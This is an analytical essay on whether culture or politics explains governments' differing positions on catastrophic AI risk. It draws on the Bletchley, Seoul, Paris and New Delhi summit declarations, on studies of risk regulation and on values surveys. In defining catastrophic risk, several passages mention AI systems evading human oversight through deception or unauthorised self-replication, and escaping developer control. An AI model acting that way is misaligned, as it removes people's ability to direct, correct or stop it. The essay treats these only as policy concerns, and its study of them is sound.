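# Political and Cultural Explanations of Disagreement over Catastrophic AI Risk

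## What governments disagree about, and what counts as politics or culture

Governments disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and about what to do if it could. Some want binding rules for the companies that build it, or agreements with other states. Others treat talk of catastrophe as harmful to economic growth. Several have changed position within a couple of years. Explanations of this pattern usually appeal to either culture or politics. On the cultural account, governments see different dangers because Chinese, American and European societies inherited different ideas about the individual, the state and technology. On the political account, governments' positions depend on who holds office, which states are rivals and which industries stand to gain. Which account is right matters in practice, because reconciling different moral views requires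 different work from writing an agreement that lasts beyond the next election.

The events of 2023 to 2025 make the cultural account look doubtful. In November 2023 the United States, Britain and China all backed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. Fifteen months later, at a summit in Paris, China signed the closing declaration while the United States and Britain refused. The moral traditions of the two countries that refused had not changed in the meantime, but their governments had. Labour had replaced Rishi Sunak's Conservatives, who were in office for Bletchley, as the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records, and Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden.

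Britain and the United States refused to sign for very different reasons, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from a Washington think tank. A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. The German broadcaster DW (2025) quoted a call for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but the text mostly concerned access to AI, jobs and sustainability. Signatures are therefore a poor way to compare governments' views on catastrophic risk, since we can infer very little about China's view from its decision to sign and can't conclude from Britain's refusal that it had stopped worrying.

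### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes death or disruption on a very large scale. Someone could misuse an AI system, for example to help make a biological weapon. A system that runs something essential could fail by accident. People could also lose control of an AI system, meaning they can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Most of the worry concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

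Experts dispute loss of control more than any other form of catastrophic AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts that grew out of the Bletchley summit, lists three conditions for it: a system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use its capabilities that way, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. Some experts find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible. Others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

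The word "catastrophic" also covers a wide range of harms. California set a lower bound in 2025. Its law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. The law firm Goodwin, in *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), contrasts such risks with more immediate concerns such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

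Definitions of loss of control vary too. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any risk from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The international experts reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. So two governments can both acknowledge "catastrophic risk" or "loss of control" when one means a bad industrial accident and the other means the end of human civilisation. Some of the apparent agreement and disagreement between governments probably comes from these differences in definition.

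### The three parts of a national position

A national position consists of what a government acknowledges about catastrophic AI risk, what it requires at home and what it will agree with other states. A government may go further on one of these than on another, because they place different burdens on different people. A minister can acknowledge a danger just by giving a speech. Domestic rules impose costs on companies, which can lobby against them or leave. An international commitment limits what a government can do later, and its value depends on whether other governments comply.

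Britain in late 2026 shows that a government can warn of danger from AI without proposing binding domestic rules. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned of "a dangerous tipping point" as AI advances towards systems that could build themselves. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his proposed "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries, under which developers would disclose risks and independent experts would check how they manage them. At home the government has asked companies to be transparent and offered to evaluate their models, but it has not proposed a law to compel them. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is seeking international agreement first and leaving dedicated legislation until later, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight.

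A week after the speech, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that one reason for holding back was that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, had already found that the government was struggling in October to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

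Britain would rank among the most worried governments in the world on acknowledgement of catastrophic AI risk, but not on binding domestic rules for frontier developers. The same moral traditions underlie both the warnings and the lack of a law, so they can hardly explain the gap. Reynolds gave dependence on foreign suppliers as the reason.

### What would count as a cultural explanation

A cultural explanation accounts for a national position by values, beliefs or moral traditions widely shared in a society. A moral tradition is a long-lived body of ethical thought and practice, such as Confucianism, Christianity or liberalism. A cultural explanation need not involve a moral tradition. A public might distrust technology companies, or trust its own officials, for reasons unrelated to any such tradition, and an explanation based on that attitude would still be cultural.

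Younas (2025), a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* that the picture of AI as a dangerous new species is far from universal, which could help support a cultural explanation of the disagreement over catastrophic risk. In Islamic accounts of the end times, figures of immense power appear as part of a divinely guided moral journey. Confucian thought is concerned with how to embed power in harmonious relationships, and many African and Indigenous American cosmologies place powerful non-human agents in a web of mutual obligations. If governments followed these traditions, we would expect alarm about AI to be concentrated in the West.

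The countries at Bletchley do not fit that prediction well. China, Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Nigeria and Rwanda all joined a declaration that acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm. Signing commits a government to little, so this is weak evidence, but it counts against the theory. Younas does not claim that the traditions determine policy, and treats culture as something that adapts and borrows. Younas also finds convergence among more than 100 statements of AI principles from around the world on themes such as safety, fairness and long-term responsibility.

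A difference between countries would be better evidence for a cultural explanation if it matched their traditions and persisted when governments changed, alliances shifted and industries grew or shrank. The evidence would be stronger still if countries with similar traditions but different interests took similar positions.

### Government, rivalry and industry

A political explanation attributes a country's position to who governs it, its relations with rival states, or the interests of industry. These are separate mechanisms, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

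If a country's position depends on which government is in office, it should change soon after a new party or leader takes power, even if the country's rivals and industries stay roughly the same. A position that lasts through several such changes is evidence against this explanation. Timing alone can mislead, since a new leader may take office in the same year that a new technology appears.

If rivalry explains the disagreement instead, we would expect governments to resist restraint most where a competitor could use the time to pull ahead, whichever party is in office, and to accept limits more readily when the competitor accepts them too. We would expect this even between competing states with similar moral traditions. Speeches alone are not enough evidence of rivalry, because people who want faster AI development for other reasons can also use a rivalry narrative (a public account of AI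 as a contest between states that one of them must win).

If industrial interests shape governments' positions, those positions should depend on which companies a rule would hurt. A government whose companies build frontier models has more to lose from strict limits on them than one whose companies only buy access, although buyers may be timid too if Reynolds is right. Positions should also shift when investment arrives or companies change their requests, and a law's exemptions should match what the companies it covers asked for. The Paris summit is weak evidence for this explanation. France moved the emphasis from safety to "action", meaning adoption of AI, and according to CSIS the large format helped its aim of attracting investors. The French government announced commitments of more than €109 billion, but a host that sincerely believed in the benefits of AI would have welcomed the money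 too.

Another possible explanation, neither political nor cultural, is that the facts have changed. The international experts, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. By the end of November 2026, Burnham was reading aloud a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. AISI reported that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). AISI also found no reliable proof that current safety methods will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

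A government that becomes more worried after reading such a letter may simply be learning from new evidence. New evidence is a weaker explanation when two governments can read the same public findings and reach opposite conclusions in the same month.

### The argument from misunderstanding

In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and three colleagues, working in Britain and China, examined the mistrust between the United States and China. They traced it to a history of political tension and to divergent philosophical traditions, which make the two sides' values seem irreconcilable. They argued that this perception is often exaggerated, and that people underestimate how much of the mistrust comes from misunderstanding rather than fundamental disagreement.

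The best example of misperception from ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues involves the translation of China's 2017 national AI plan. The plan set the goal of becoming "a primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Some English translations had "the world's primary AI innovation center", and Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company, told an audience that the Chinese government had said it would dominate the AI industries. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also noted that Western observers often assume Chinese indifference to privacy, although in November 2019 the Chinese authorities banned 100 apps for violating data privacy standards. These cases show that misperceptions exist, but not how much correcting them would reduce mistrust.

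The five gave two reasons why cooperation is possible even where values really conflict. First, cooperation does not require agreement on every area of AI. Countries can keep different standards for AI in healthcare, for example, while agreeing on standards for military uses that could set off an unwanted escalation. Second, people can agree on a practical rule while disagreeing about the principles behind it, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. The philosopher John Rawls's related idea of an overlapping consensus describes groups that support the same norm for different reasons. Human rights are the standard example, since Buddhist and Western thinkers can endorse the same rights while holding very different views of the individual's place in the cosmos.

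Critics reply that norms reached in this way may be too thin to mean anything or too fragile to last. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues answer that a norm is sturdier when several traditions support it independently, provided that each has a substantive reason to do so. An agreement from November 2026 illustrates both positions. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, even as Washington tightened its ban on Chinese companies. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. Differing traditions and open rivalry did not prevent a narrow agreement, but it is unknown whether the agreement restrains anyone.

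The 2020 paper's emphasis on misunderstanding fits awkwardly with its suggestion that avoiding threats to safety and security may be an easier starting point for consensus, because every culture values both. If so, catastrophic AI risk should be among the easiest subjects to agree on. If governments still cannot agree on it, clashing values are probably not the cause. Mistranslation does not seem a likely cause either, since the American and British governments share a language and refused the same text in Paris for different reasons.

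The explanation from interests and power and the explanation from misunderstanding both play down conflicts of value, but they imply different remedies. If misunderstanding is the obstacle, then translations, exchange programmes and conferences on other continents should help, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues recommended all of these. But a government or company that gains from refusing may still refuse when both sides understand each other perfectly. They acknowledged that power and political tension were probably significant barriers in their own right, and left them to further research.

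ÓhÉigeartaigh later moved some way in that direction, telling Gabbott in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* that any race was between American technology companies. ÓhÉigeartaigh also worried that people were using the need to stay ahead of China to justify moving faster than would be ideal. On that view, a mistranslated plan still does damage, but partly because it is useful to people who want to justify moving faster.

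### A weak thesis and a strong one

The weak version of the political explanation is that politics explains most of the change in national positions over time. The strong version is that moral tradition explains little about any aspect of those positions, including the lasting differences between countries and which dangers governments take seriously.

The weak thesis could be true and the strong one false. Elections might account for every swing in American policy, and Chinese leaders for every swing in China's, while the two countries swing around different midpoints that reflect old ideas about the state. Politics would then explain the changes within each country, and tradition would explain the gap between them. Evidence about reversals cannot settle whether this is so. That requires comparing countries with similar politics and different traditions, or different politics and similar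 traditions, and there are few clean comparisons of either kind.

Different findings would also count against each thesis. Evidence against the weak thesis would be that positions mostly change when new evidence about AI arrives, while leaders, rivals and industries stay the same. Evidence against the strong thesis would be that stable differences between countries follow their moral traditions even after allowing for interests. Because the strong thesis concerns only moral tradition, it could still hold if some other part of culture matters, such as trust in officials. Theories in which culture shapes politics are a more serious challenge to it, because if a moral tradition helps decide who governs or which countries are seen as rivals, its effects could look political.

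## The argument that culture changes too slowly to explain the disagreement

The weak thesis, that politics explains most of the change in national positions, draws much of its appeal from a simple argument about speed:

1. Moral traditions change over generations.
2. Some national positions on catastrophic AI risk have reversed within months.
3. Something that stays nearly constant cannot by itself explain a change.
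4. So something other than moral tradition explains the reversals.

The conclusion follows, but it is narrow. The "something other than moral tradition" could be a new government, a rival's breakthrough or an alarming test result, so ruling out tradition does not by itself show that politics is the cause.

### How fast values change

Values change slowly partly because nobody has the authority to change them. The economist Gérard Roland contrasts them with political institutions, which a revolution can replace almost overnight, in *Fast-Moving and Slow-Moving Institutions* (2004). Many social norms also rest on religions whose basic precepts have hardly changed in centuries. In *The concept of culture*, the social psychologist Geert Hofstede writes that children learn national values before the age of ten, from parents who learned theirs just as early. The collapse of communism in Europe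 was a good test of this. In *The Long-Run Weight of Communism or the Weight of Long-Run History?* (2010), Roland found that values and beliefs changed very slowly despite massive changes in institutions.

Surveys give a rough idea of how fast culture changes. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The share of Australians who called obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39% in the country's first survey to 18% in its latest. In Pakistan the share rose from 32% to 49%. Even if Australia's whole change happened within twenty years, it averaged about one percentage point a year. At that pace, the share would change by little more than a point in the fifteen months between the Bletchley and Paris summits.

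Some attitudes change much faster, and Roland himself gives tolerance of cigarettes as an example. This is a problem for the argument, because attitudes to AI resemble attitudes to a dangerous product more closely than they resemble ideas about children's obedience, and hardly anyone learned what to think of frontier models from their parents before the age of ten.

The first premise therefore holds for moral traditions such as Confucianism or liberalism, but not for everything a cultural explanation could include. For example, if a public came to fear AI within a year, its shared beliefs would have changed as quickly as any government's policy.

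### How many reversals there have been

The clearest reversal is that of the United States, which signed the Bletchley declaration under Biden and refused to sign the Paris statement under Trump. Britain did the same, but it is a poor example because the text had changed at least as much as the British position. A government has reversed itself only if it changes its position on the same issue, such as what it requires at home.

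One genuine reversal is enough to show that something that changes faster than tradition affects national positions, but the weak thesis is about most of the change in those positions, so supporting it would take many more reversals. Governments have been taking public positions on catastrophic AI risk for only about three years, and one American election accounts for much of the change in that time. Three years is also too short to tell whether a change will last or the next government will undo it.

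### Differences between countries and changes over time

Suppose someone scored how seriously each government takes catastrophic AI risk, from 0 to 10, every year. Some of the variation in the scores would come from lasting differences between countries. The rest would come from each country moving around its own average. Statisticians split the total like this:

Total variation = variation between countries + variation within countries over time

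Σᵢ Σₜ (yᵢₜ − ȳ)² = T Σᵢ (ȳᵢ − ȳ)² + Σᵢ Σₜ (yᵢₜ − ȳᵢ)²

Here yᵢₜ is the score of country i in year t, ȳᵢ is that country's average over all T years, and ȳ is the average over every country and year.

In an invented example, Country A scores 9 one year and 3 the next, while Country B scores 4 in both years. Their averages are 6 and 4, and the overall average is 5. The squared deviations from the overall average sum to 16 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 22. Of this total, 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 is variation between countries and 9 + 9 = 18 is variation within countries, all of it from Country A. A moral tradition that did not change over those two years could have produced all of the variation between countries, but it could not have produced the variation within Country A on its own.

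The argument from speed therefore applies to change within countries and doesn't settle what explains the differences between them. If anything, slow change makes culture a better candidate for explaining those differences when they last a long time. Beugelsdijk, Maseland and van Hoorn compared two generations in *Are Scores on Hofstede's Dimensions of National Culture Stable over Time?* (2015) and found that societies had on average become more individualist and less accepting of hierarchy. But they had mostly shifted together, so the cultural distances between countries hardly changed. Similarly, *10 years' cultural variation of Croatia from pre to post accession* (2025) found that Croatia's values changed in the ten years around its accession to the EU, while its position relative to other countries did not.

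Lasting differences can have political causes too. The United States has had leading AI companies and a rivalry with China under both Biden and Trump, and either the companies or the rivalry could keep its average position different from Europe's. So culture is not the default explanation for the variation between countries.

When the set of countries changes, differences between countries can also be mistaken for change over time. Jackson and Medvedev had to account for this, since values would appear to diverge if later surveys included more unusual countries. They separated each country's average distinctiveness from its change between surveys, and only the change had a statistically significant effect. Anyone who counts signatures at successive AI summits faces the same problem, because the guest list changes.

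### How a constant can contribute to a change

The third premise contains the words "by itself" for a good reason. A tradition that never changes can still affect how strongly a country reacts to something that does. In symbols:

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + bᵢxₜ

A country's score can be modelled as aᵢ + bᵢxₜ, where aᵢ is its usual level, xₜ is the size of a shock, and bᵢ is the country's sensitivity to that shock. The argument from speed rules out aᵢ as an explanation of changes in the score. But if tradition helps to set bᵢ, the same event will change two countries' scores by different amounts, and an unchanging tradition will explain part of the difference.

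The Chernobyl accident of 1986, a well-known example, spread radioactivity over much of northern Europe. *Environmental policies in their cultural and historical contexts* recounts that public reactions varied so much that commentators joked about the ill effects stopping at the German-French border. Culture may explain the difference, but an industrial explanation fits equally well. France already got most of its electricity from nuclear power, so its government and its largest utility had strong reasons to play the accident down.

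This objection is harder to sustain for the United States. If American traditions set the country's sensitivity to news about AI, the country should react similarly to similar news whoever is president. A defender of the cultural explanation could answer that each president brings in people from a different moral community. That answer relies on cultural cognition, people's tendency to judge dangers according to their group's values, and gives up the idea of one national tradition.

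Roland describes another way slow change can cause fast change. Values may drift until political institutions no longer fit them, much as pressure along a fault line builds for years and then causes an earthquake. This could explain a sudden and lasting shift in the direction values were already moving, but not why the shift would arrive on inauguration day or why a later government would reverse it.

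### The precedent in risk regulation

Scholars of regulation had much the same dispute over consumer and environmental risks. *The Politics of Precaution* (Vogel 2012) compares American and European rules on these risks over five decades. Between 1960 and 1990 the American rules were generally stricter, for example on pesticides, car emissions and the approval of new drugs. After about 1990 European rules became stricter than American ones. Europe banned hormones in beef, restricted genetically modified crops and passed a comprehensive law on chemical safety.

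Vogel rejects a cultural explanation because of the third premise of the argument from speed. The law professor Noga Morag-Levine (2014) quotes it in *The History of Precaution* as "a variable cannot be explained by a constant". European faith in the state and American hostility to big government are both old, so they cannot explain why the United States spent three decades passing the more extensive and costly rules. Vogel had earlier argued that countries have distinct styles of regulation, but abandoned that view.

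Vogel's own explanation, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), has three parts. First, public pressure for new rules became stronger in Europe than in the United States. Second, American support for environmental regulation, which was bipartisan under Richard Nixon and George H. W. Bush, split along party lines in the 1990s, but centre-right politicians in Europe often continued to back strict rules. Third, American courts and agencies increasingly demanded formal risk assessments, whereas Europeans, after several regulatory failures, adopted the precautionary principle, which lets officials restrict a technology while its risks are still uncertain.

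Some of this is political only in a broad sense. A change in which risks the public will tolerate is a change in shared beliefs, so a cultural theorist could reasonably count it as cultural.

A rival book disputes that there was a large reversal at all. The editors of *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), the law professor Jonathan Wiener and three colleagues, thought that earlier scholars had generalised from famous cases. The statistical work began with Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*. They compiled a list of 2,878 risks, drew 100 at random and judged which side had the stricter rules in each year from 1970 through 2004. They found these patterns:

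| Pattern, 1970–2004 | Risks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

Only five of the 100 risks switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. On a scale from −1 (the United States always stricter) to +1 (Europe always stricter), the average in 2004 was below 0.1. Hammitt and colleagues called the trend after 1990 weakly consistent with Vogel's claim.

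The method probably understates real differences. The researchers found no information on the rules for 12 of the risks and scored them as ties. They gave every risk the same weight and did not measure how much stricter one side was, so a reversal on a few major risks would hardly affect the average. They also compared the rules on paper and left out enforcement.

The two books also covered different risks. Vogel looked only at those caused by business, while the random sample included crime, recreation and terrorism. Random sampling is the better way to find out whether Americans or Europeans have a general attitude to risk, but Vogel's narrower set is closer to AI policy, where governments are also deciding how far to restrict large companies.

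Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) point out in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* that both books reject the idea of fixed national cultures of risk. Vogel rejects it because he found a pattern that changed, and Wiener's team because it found no consistent pattern. In the team's case studies, Europe became more cautious about genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, while the United States became more cautious about mad cow disease, fine-particle pollution, smoking and terrorism.

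The second finding is a bigger problem for cultural explanations, because it shows that much of the stable difference they were supposed to explain does not exist. It also means that predicting a country's AI policy from its reputation for caution is risky. Still, one side was stricter throughout for 20 of the 100 risks, and the study does not rule out a cultural cause for those differences.

Morag-Levine thinks that both books begin too late. White phosphorus matches caused a disfiguring jaw disease in factory workers. Finland banned them in 1872, and Denmark, France, Switzerland and Britain followed by 1908. The United States imposed a prohibitive tax on them only in 1912. American food safety and factory laws also lagged behind Europe's in this period. On this longer view, the American lead of the 1970s and 1980s was an exception to an old pattern.

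Morag-Levine attributes the pattern to law. In the common-law tradition judges have the final say on whether a danger justifies regulation, while continental traditions leave more to officials. In 1976 an American appeals court let the environmental regulator phase out leaded petrol despite uncertainty about the harm. Four years later the Supreme Court, in a case about benzene, required regulators to show that a risk was significant enough to justify a rule. This is good evidence for the objection that culture limits how far politics can change policy. American politicians could pass precautionary laws, but those laws were hard to sustain because of a much older idea of what the state may do without proof.

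If a thirty-year period can mislead, three years of AI policy certainly can. But Morag-Levine says the historical examples are anecdotal, and the theory does not explain why the exception came when it did or lasted as long as it did. Legal traditions also differ from moral ones in being enforced by courts.

### Similar values and different rules

A related argument compares countries instead of points in time. If two societies have similar values but regulate AI differently, similar values are not enough to produce the same policy. Agreement between societies with very different values would also show that such differences need not prevent it.

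The usual example of the first case is the United States and the European Union. *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) compares them partly because people often describe them as sharing values such as representative democracy, the rule of law and freedom. In 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that would ban some uses, such as social scoring, and impose duties on the providers of high-risk systems, with fines of up to 6% of a company's global turnover. A version has since become law, while Congress has passed nothing comparable.

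Roberts and colleagues also give the best reply. They argue that Europeans see individual rights as serving collective wellbeing and reject a laissez-faire idea of freedom. Two societies can therefore endorse the same values but rank or interpret them differently. The example is also weaker for catastrophic risk than for AI in general, because they criticised the draft for concentrating on harm to individuals and neglecting wider disruption.

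How similar two cultures are depends on how one measures them. *Machine Learning Culture* (2025) estimates the distance between two countries by how accurately an algorithm can tell their people apart. On this measure, Poland is among the countries closest to the United States, and Spain and Sweden are among the closest to China. All three are now subject to the same AI Act because they belong to the European Union. Political membership overrode cultural distance in this case, although we cannot tell from a shared law what each country would have chosen alone. The result for Sweden also suggests that closeness in surveyed values is a poor guide to shared moral traditions, since Sweden is not Confucian.

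It is easy to find culturally distant societies that agree, if signing a joint statement counts as agreement. India and Rwanda are among the countries farthest from the United States on the same measure, and both joined it in signing the Bletchley Declaration. In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. This is a more demanding case because the United States and China are rivals as well as culturally distant, but the agreement's effect is unknown.

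Picking pairs in this way repeats the mistake that Wiener's team found in studies of regulation, which was to rely on a few famous examples that can support almost any theory. A fairer test would be to draw pairs of countries at random and check whether those with closer values also have closer AI policies, after allowing for their alliances and industries. If they did, the strong thesis would be hard to maintain, however many exceptions its defenders could name.

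## The summit declarations and who refused to sign them

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments met at four international summits on AI, each of which ended with a declaration. Each host chose a different subject, and only the first two declarations deal with catastrophic risk at all. The public lists of signatories are therefore not a reliable record of which governments take that risk seriously and which have changed their minds.

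### Bletchley and Seoul

Sunak's government wanted the Bletchley summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It limited the meeting to 100 people from 30 countries. In the declaration that the UK government published, 28 countries and the European Union said that catastrophic harm could result from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

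The signatories promised much less about what they would do. They resolved to study the risks together and to build "respective risk-based policies". They also accepted that national approaches might differ, so a government could sign without planning any new laws.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Beforehand, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak published a joint article promoting "innovation, safety, and inclusivity", as the Korea Economic Institute recounts, so safety was already only one of three goals. Even so, ministers went into more detail about catastrophic risk than governments had at Bletchley. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised that a model could pose severe risks by helping non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human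 oversight, for example through deception or by replicating itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the following summit in France.

Twenty-seven countries, including the United States and Britain, signed the ministerial statement along with the European Union, but China did not. China is also missing from the previous day's shorter leaders' declaration, which lists ten countries and the European Union (UK government, 2024). It is unclear from the lists whether China objected to the wording or had some other reason. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had backed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the ministerial statement, so a country's absence isn't necessarily a refusal to sign.

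### Paris

France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. ÓhÉigeartaigh, whose 2020 paper traced mistrust to misunderstanding, attended and described the change from earlier summits in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Organisations wanting to present work on security threats or companies' safety frameworks had to hire rooms in hotels around the city. The new International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. From the opening address onwards, delegates heard that existential risk was science fiction.

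Emmanuel Macron was president of France during all three summits, and France signed the declarations at both Bletchley and Seoul. The biggest change of subject in the series came when France hosted the third summit, in Paris. French moral traditions had not changed by then, so France's wish to attract investment, or Macron's own optimism about AI, is a better explanation.

In the AI Action Summit (2025) text, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those "to information integrity". They did not mention biological weapons, loss of control, or the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to bring to France. Transformer's *Leaked*, an article about a draft of the text, had already pointed out that the draft built on none of the earlier commitments.

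CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs among the signatories. Other totals circulate because an early list had 60 names: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Six countries that had backed Bletchley are missing from that early list: the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The last four had the same leaders as in November 2023, so their absence is a reason to look at the text, as well as at changes of government, when explaining who signed.

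Accounts of the American objections to multilateralism, inclusivity and environmental language come mainly from the press. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times, published during the summit, that the United States had set conditions for the statement, which was not to refer to existential risk, the environmental impacts of AI or the United Nations. The final text refers to the environment and to several United Nations initiatives, but not to existential risk. If the report is right, the statement met one of the three American conditions, and the United States still refused to sign.

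The American refusal to sign is weak evidence of the administration's view of catastrophic risk, since the text hardly touched on it. The reported condition that the text leave out existential risk is much stronger evidence, because a government that wanted other states to take that risk seriously would not ask them to omit it. The condition also fits Vice President JD Vance's announcement in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. But this is one newspaper's account of private negotiations, and the French organisers might well have left existential risk out anyway.

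Britain's official complaints concerned global governance and national security, but it also said that it "agreed with much" of the declaration and had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. PYMNTS reported that a British government source complained of wording that Britain could not amend. Downing Street denied that Britain was following the United States.

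Not everyone believed the British government's stated reasons for refusing to sign. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved opportunities to work closely with American partners. The stated concern with security was probably not just an excuse, since the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days later, but the government may also have wanted to avoid annoying the White House.

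Some of the people most worried about catastrophe wanted governments to refuse to sign. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns for AI safety, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Its co-founder, Max Tegmark, called ambiguous pledges "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration" (Taipei Times, 2025). The campaigner Andrea Miotti told Transformer that the leaked draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk".

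Signing a declaration is evidence that a government worries about catastrophe only if worried governments are more likely to sign than unworried ones. The Paris text gave worried governments no particular reason to sign, and those that agreed with the Future of Life Institute had a reason not to sign.

### Why the United States signed in New Delhi

India wanted to spread the benefits of AI to more countries and to reach a much bigger audience. It opened its summit in February 2026 to 300,000 people, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) begins with an Indian motto about the welfare and happiness of all, and covers seven subjects, including skills, science and energy efficiency. A copy from an Indian embassy lists 87 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund. The countries include the United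 States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran.

The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration. The signatories came closest to the concerns of Bletchley when they said that understanding "the potential security aspects" of AI remains important.

The United States refused to sign the declaration in Paris but signed the one in New Delhi, under the same president. The administration still opposed international rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, led the American delegation in New Delhi and said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He also argued that policies focused on safety and "speculative risks" protect established companies from competition.

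The text had changed. It contains the word "voluntary" ten times, often alongside "non-binding", and mentions respect for national sovereignty. It also comes close to meeting all three of the reported American conditions for Paris. It does not mention existential risk, and the United Nations appears only in the name of a UN fund in the list of endorsers. It mentions energy use, but the signatories connected efficiency with affordable AI and local innovation and did not mention the climate. Brookings concludes that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, also found that the emphasis on security and industry-led measures matched the administration's positions.

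A draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final version, so India did not soften the wording at the last minute to win over the Americans. American negotiators could still have influenced the text earlier, because the draft had already been revised at least once. Fortune (2026) reported that the declaration came out a day later than expected, but the delay evidently did not change the text in any important way.

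Signing also helped the United States sell its technology. At the summit, Kratsios announced new financing for developing countries that import American AI and a program to send technical volunteers to help them use it. Refusing to sign the host's declaration would have been an awkward start to that effort. This explanation rests on industrial interest and would apply to any American government with AI companies looking for customers abroad.

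Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with what it had said in Paris. It had objected that the Paris text was too unclear about global governance and too weak on national security, yet the New Delhi text contains no plan for global governance and does not mention national security. Labour was in office both times, so a change of governing party does not explain the decision. Perhaps Britain was following the United States after all, or did not want to be the only G7 member to refuse India.

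### What twelve signatures can prove

The signatures of the three governments can be put in a table, with 1 for signing and 0 for not signing:

| Summit | Does the text deal with catastrophic risk? | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paris, February 2025 | No | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
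| Average | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Each government signed three texts out of four, so each country's average equals the overall average of 0.75. The total variation, calculated as in the earlier example, is:

9 × 0.25² + 3 × 0.75² = 0.5625 + 1.6875 = 2.25

All of the variation is within countries over time rather than between them. Taken at face value, this fits the weak thesis perfectly.

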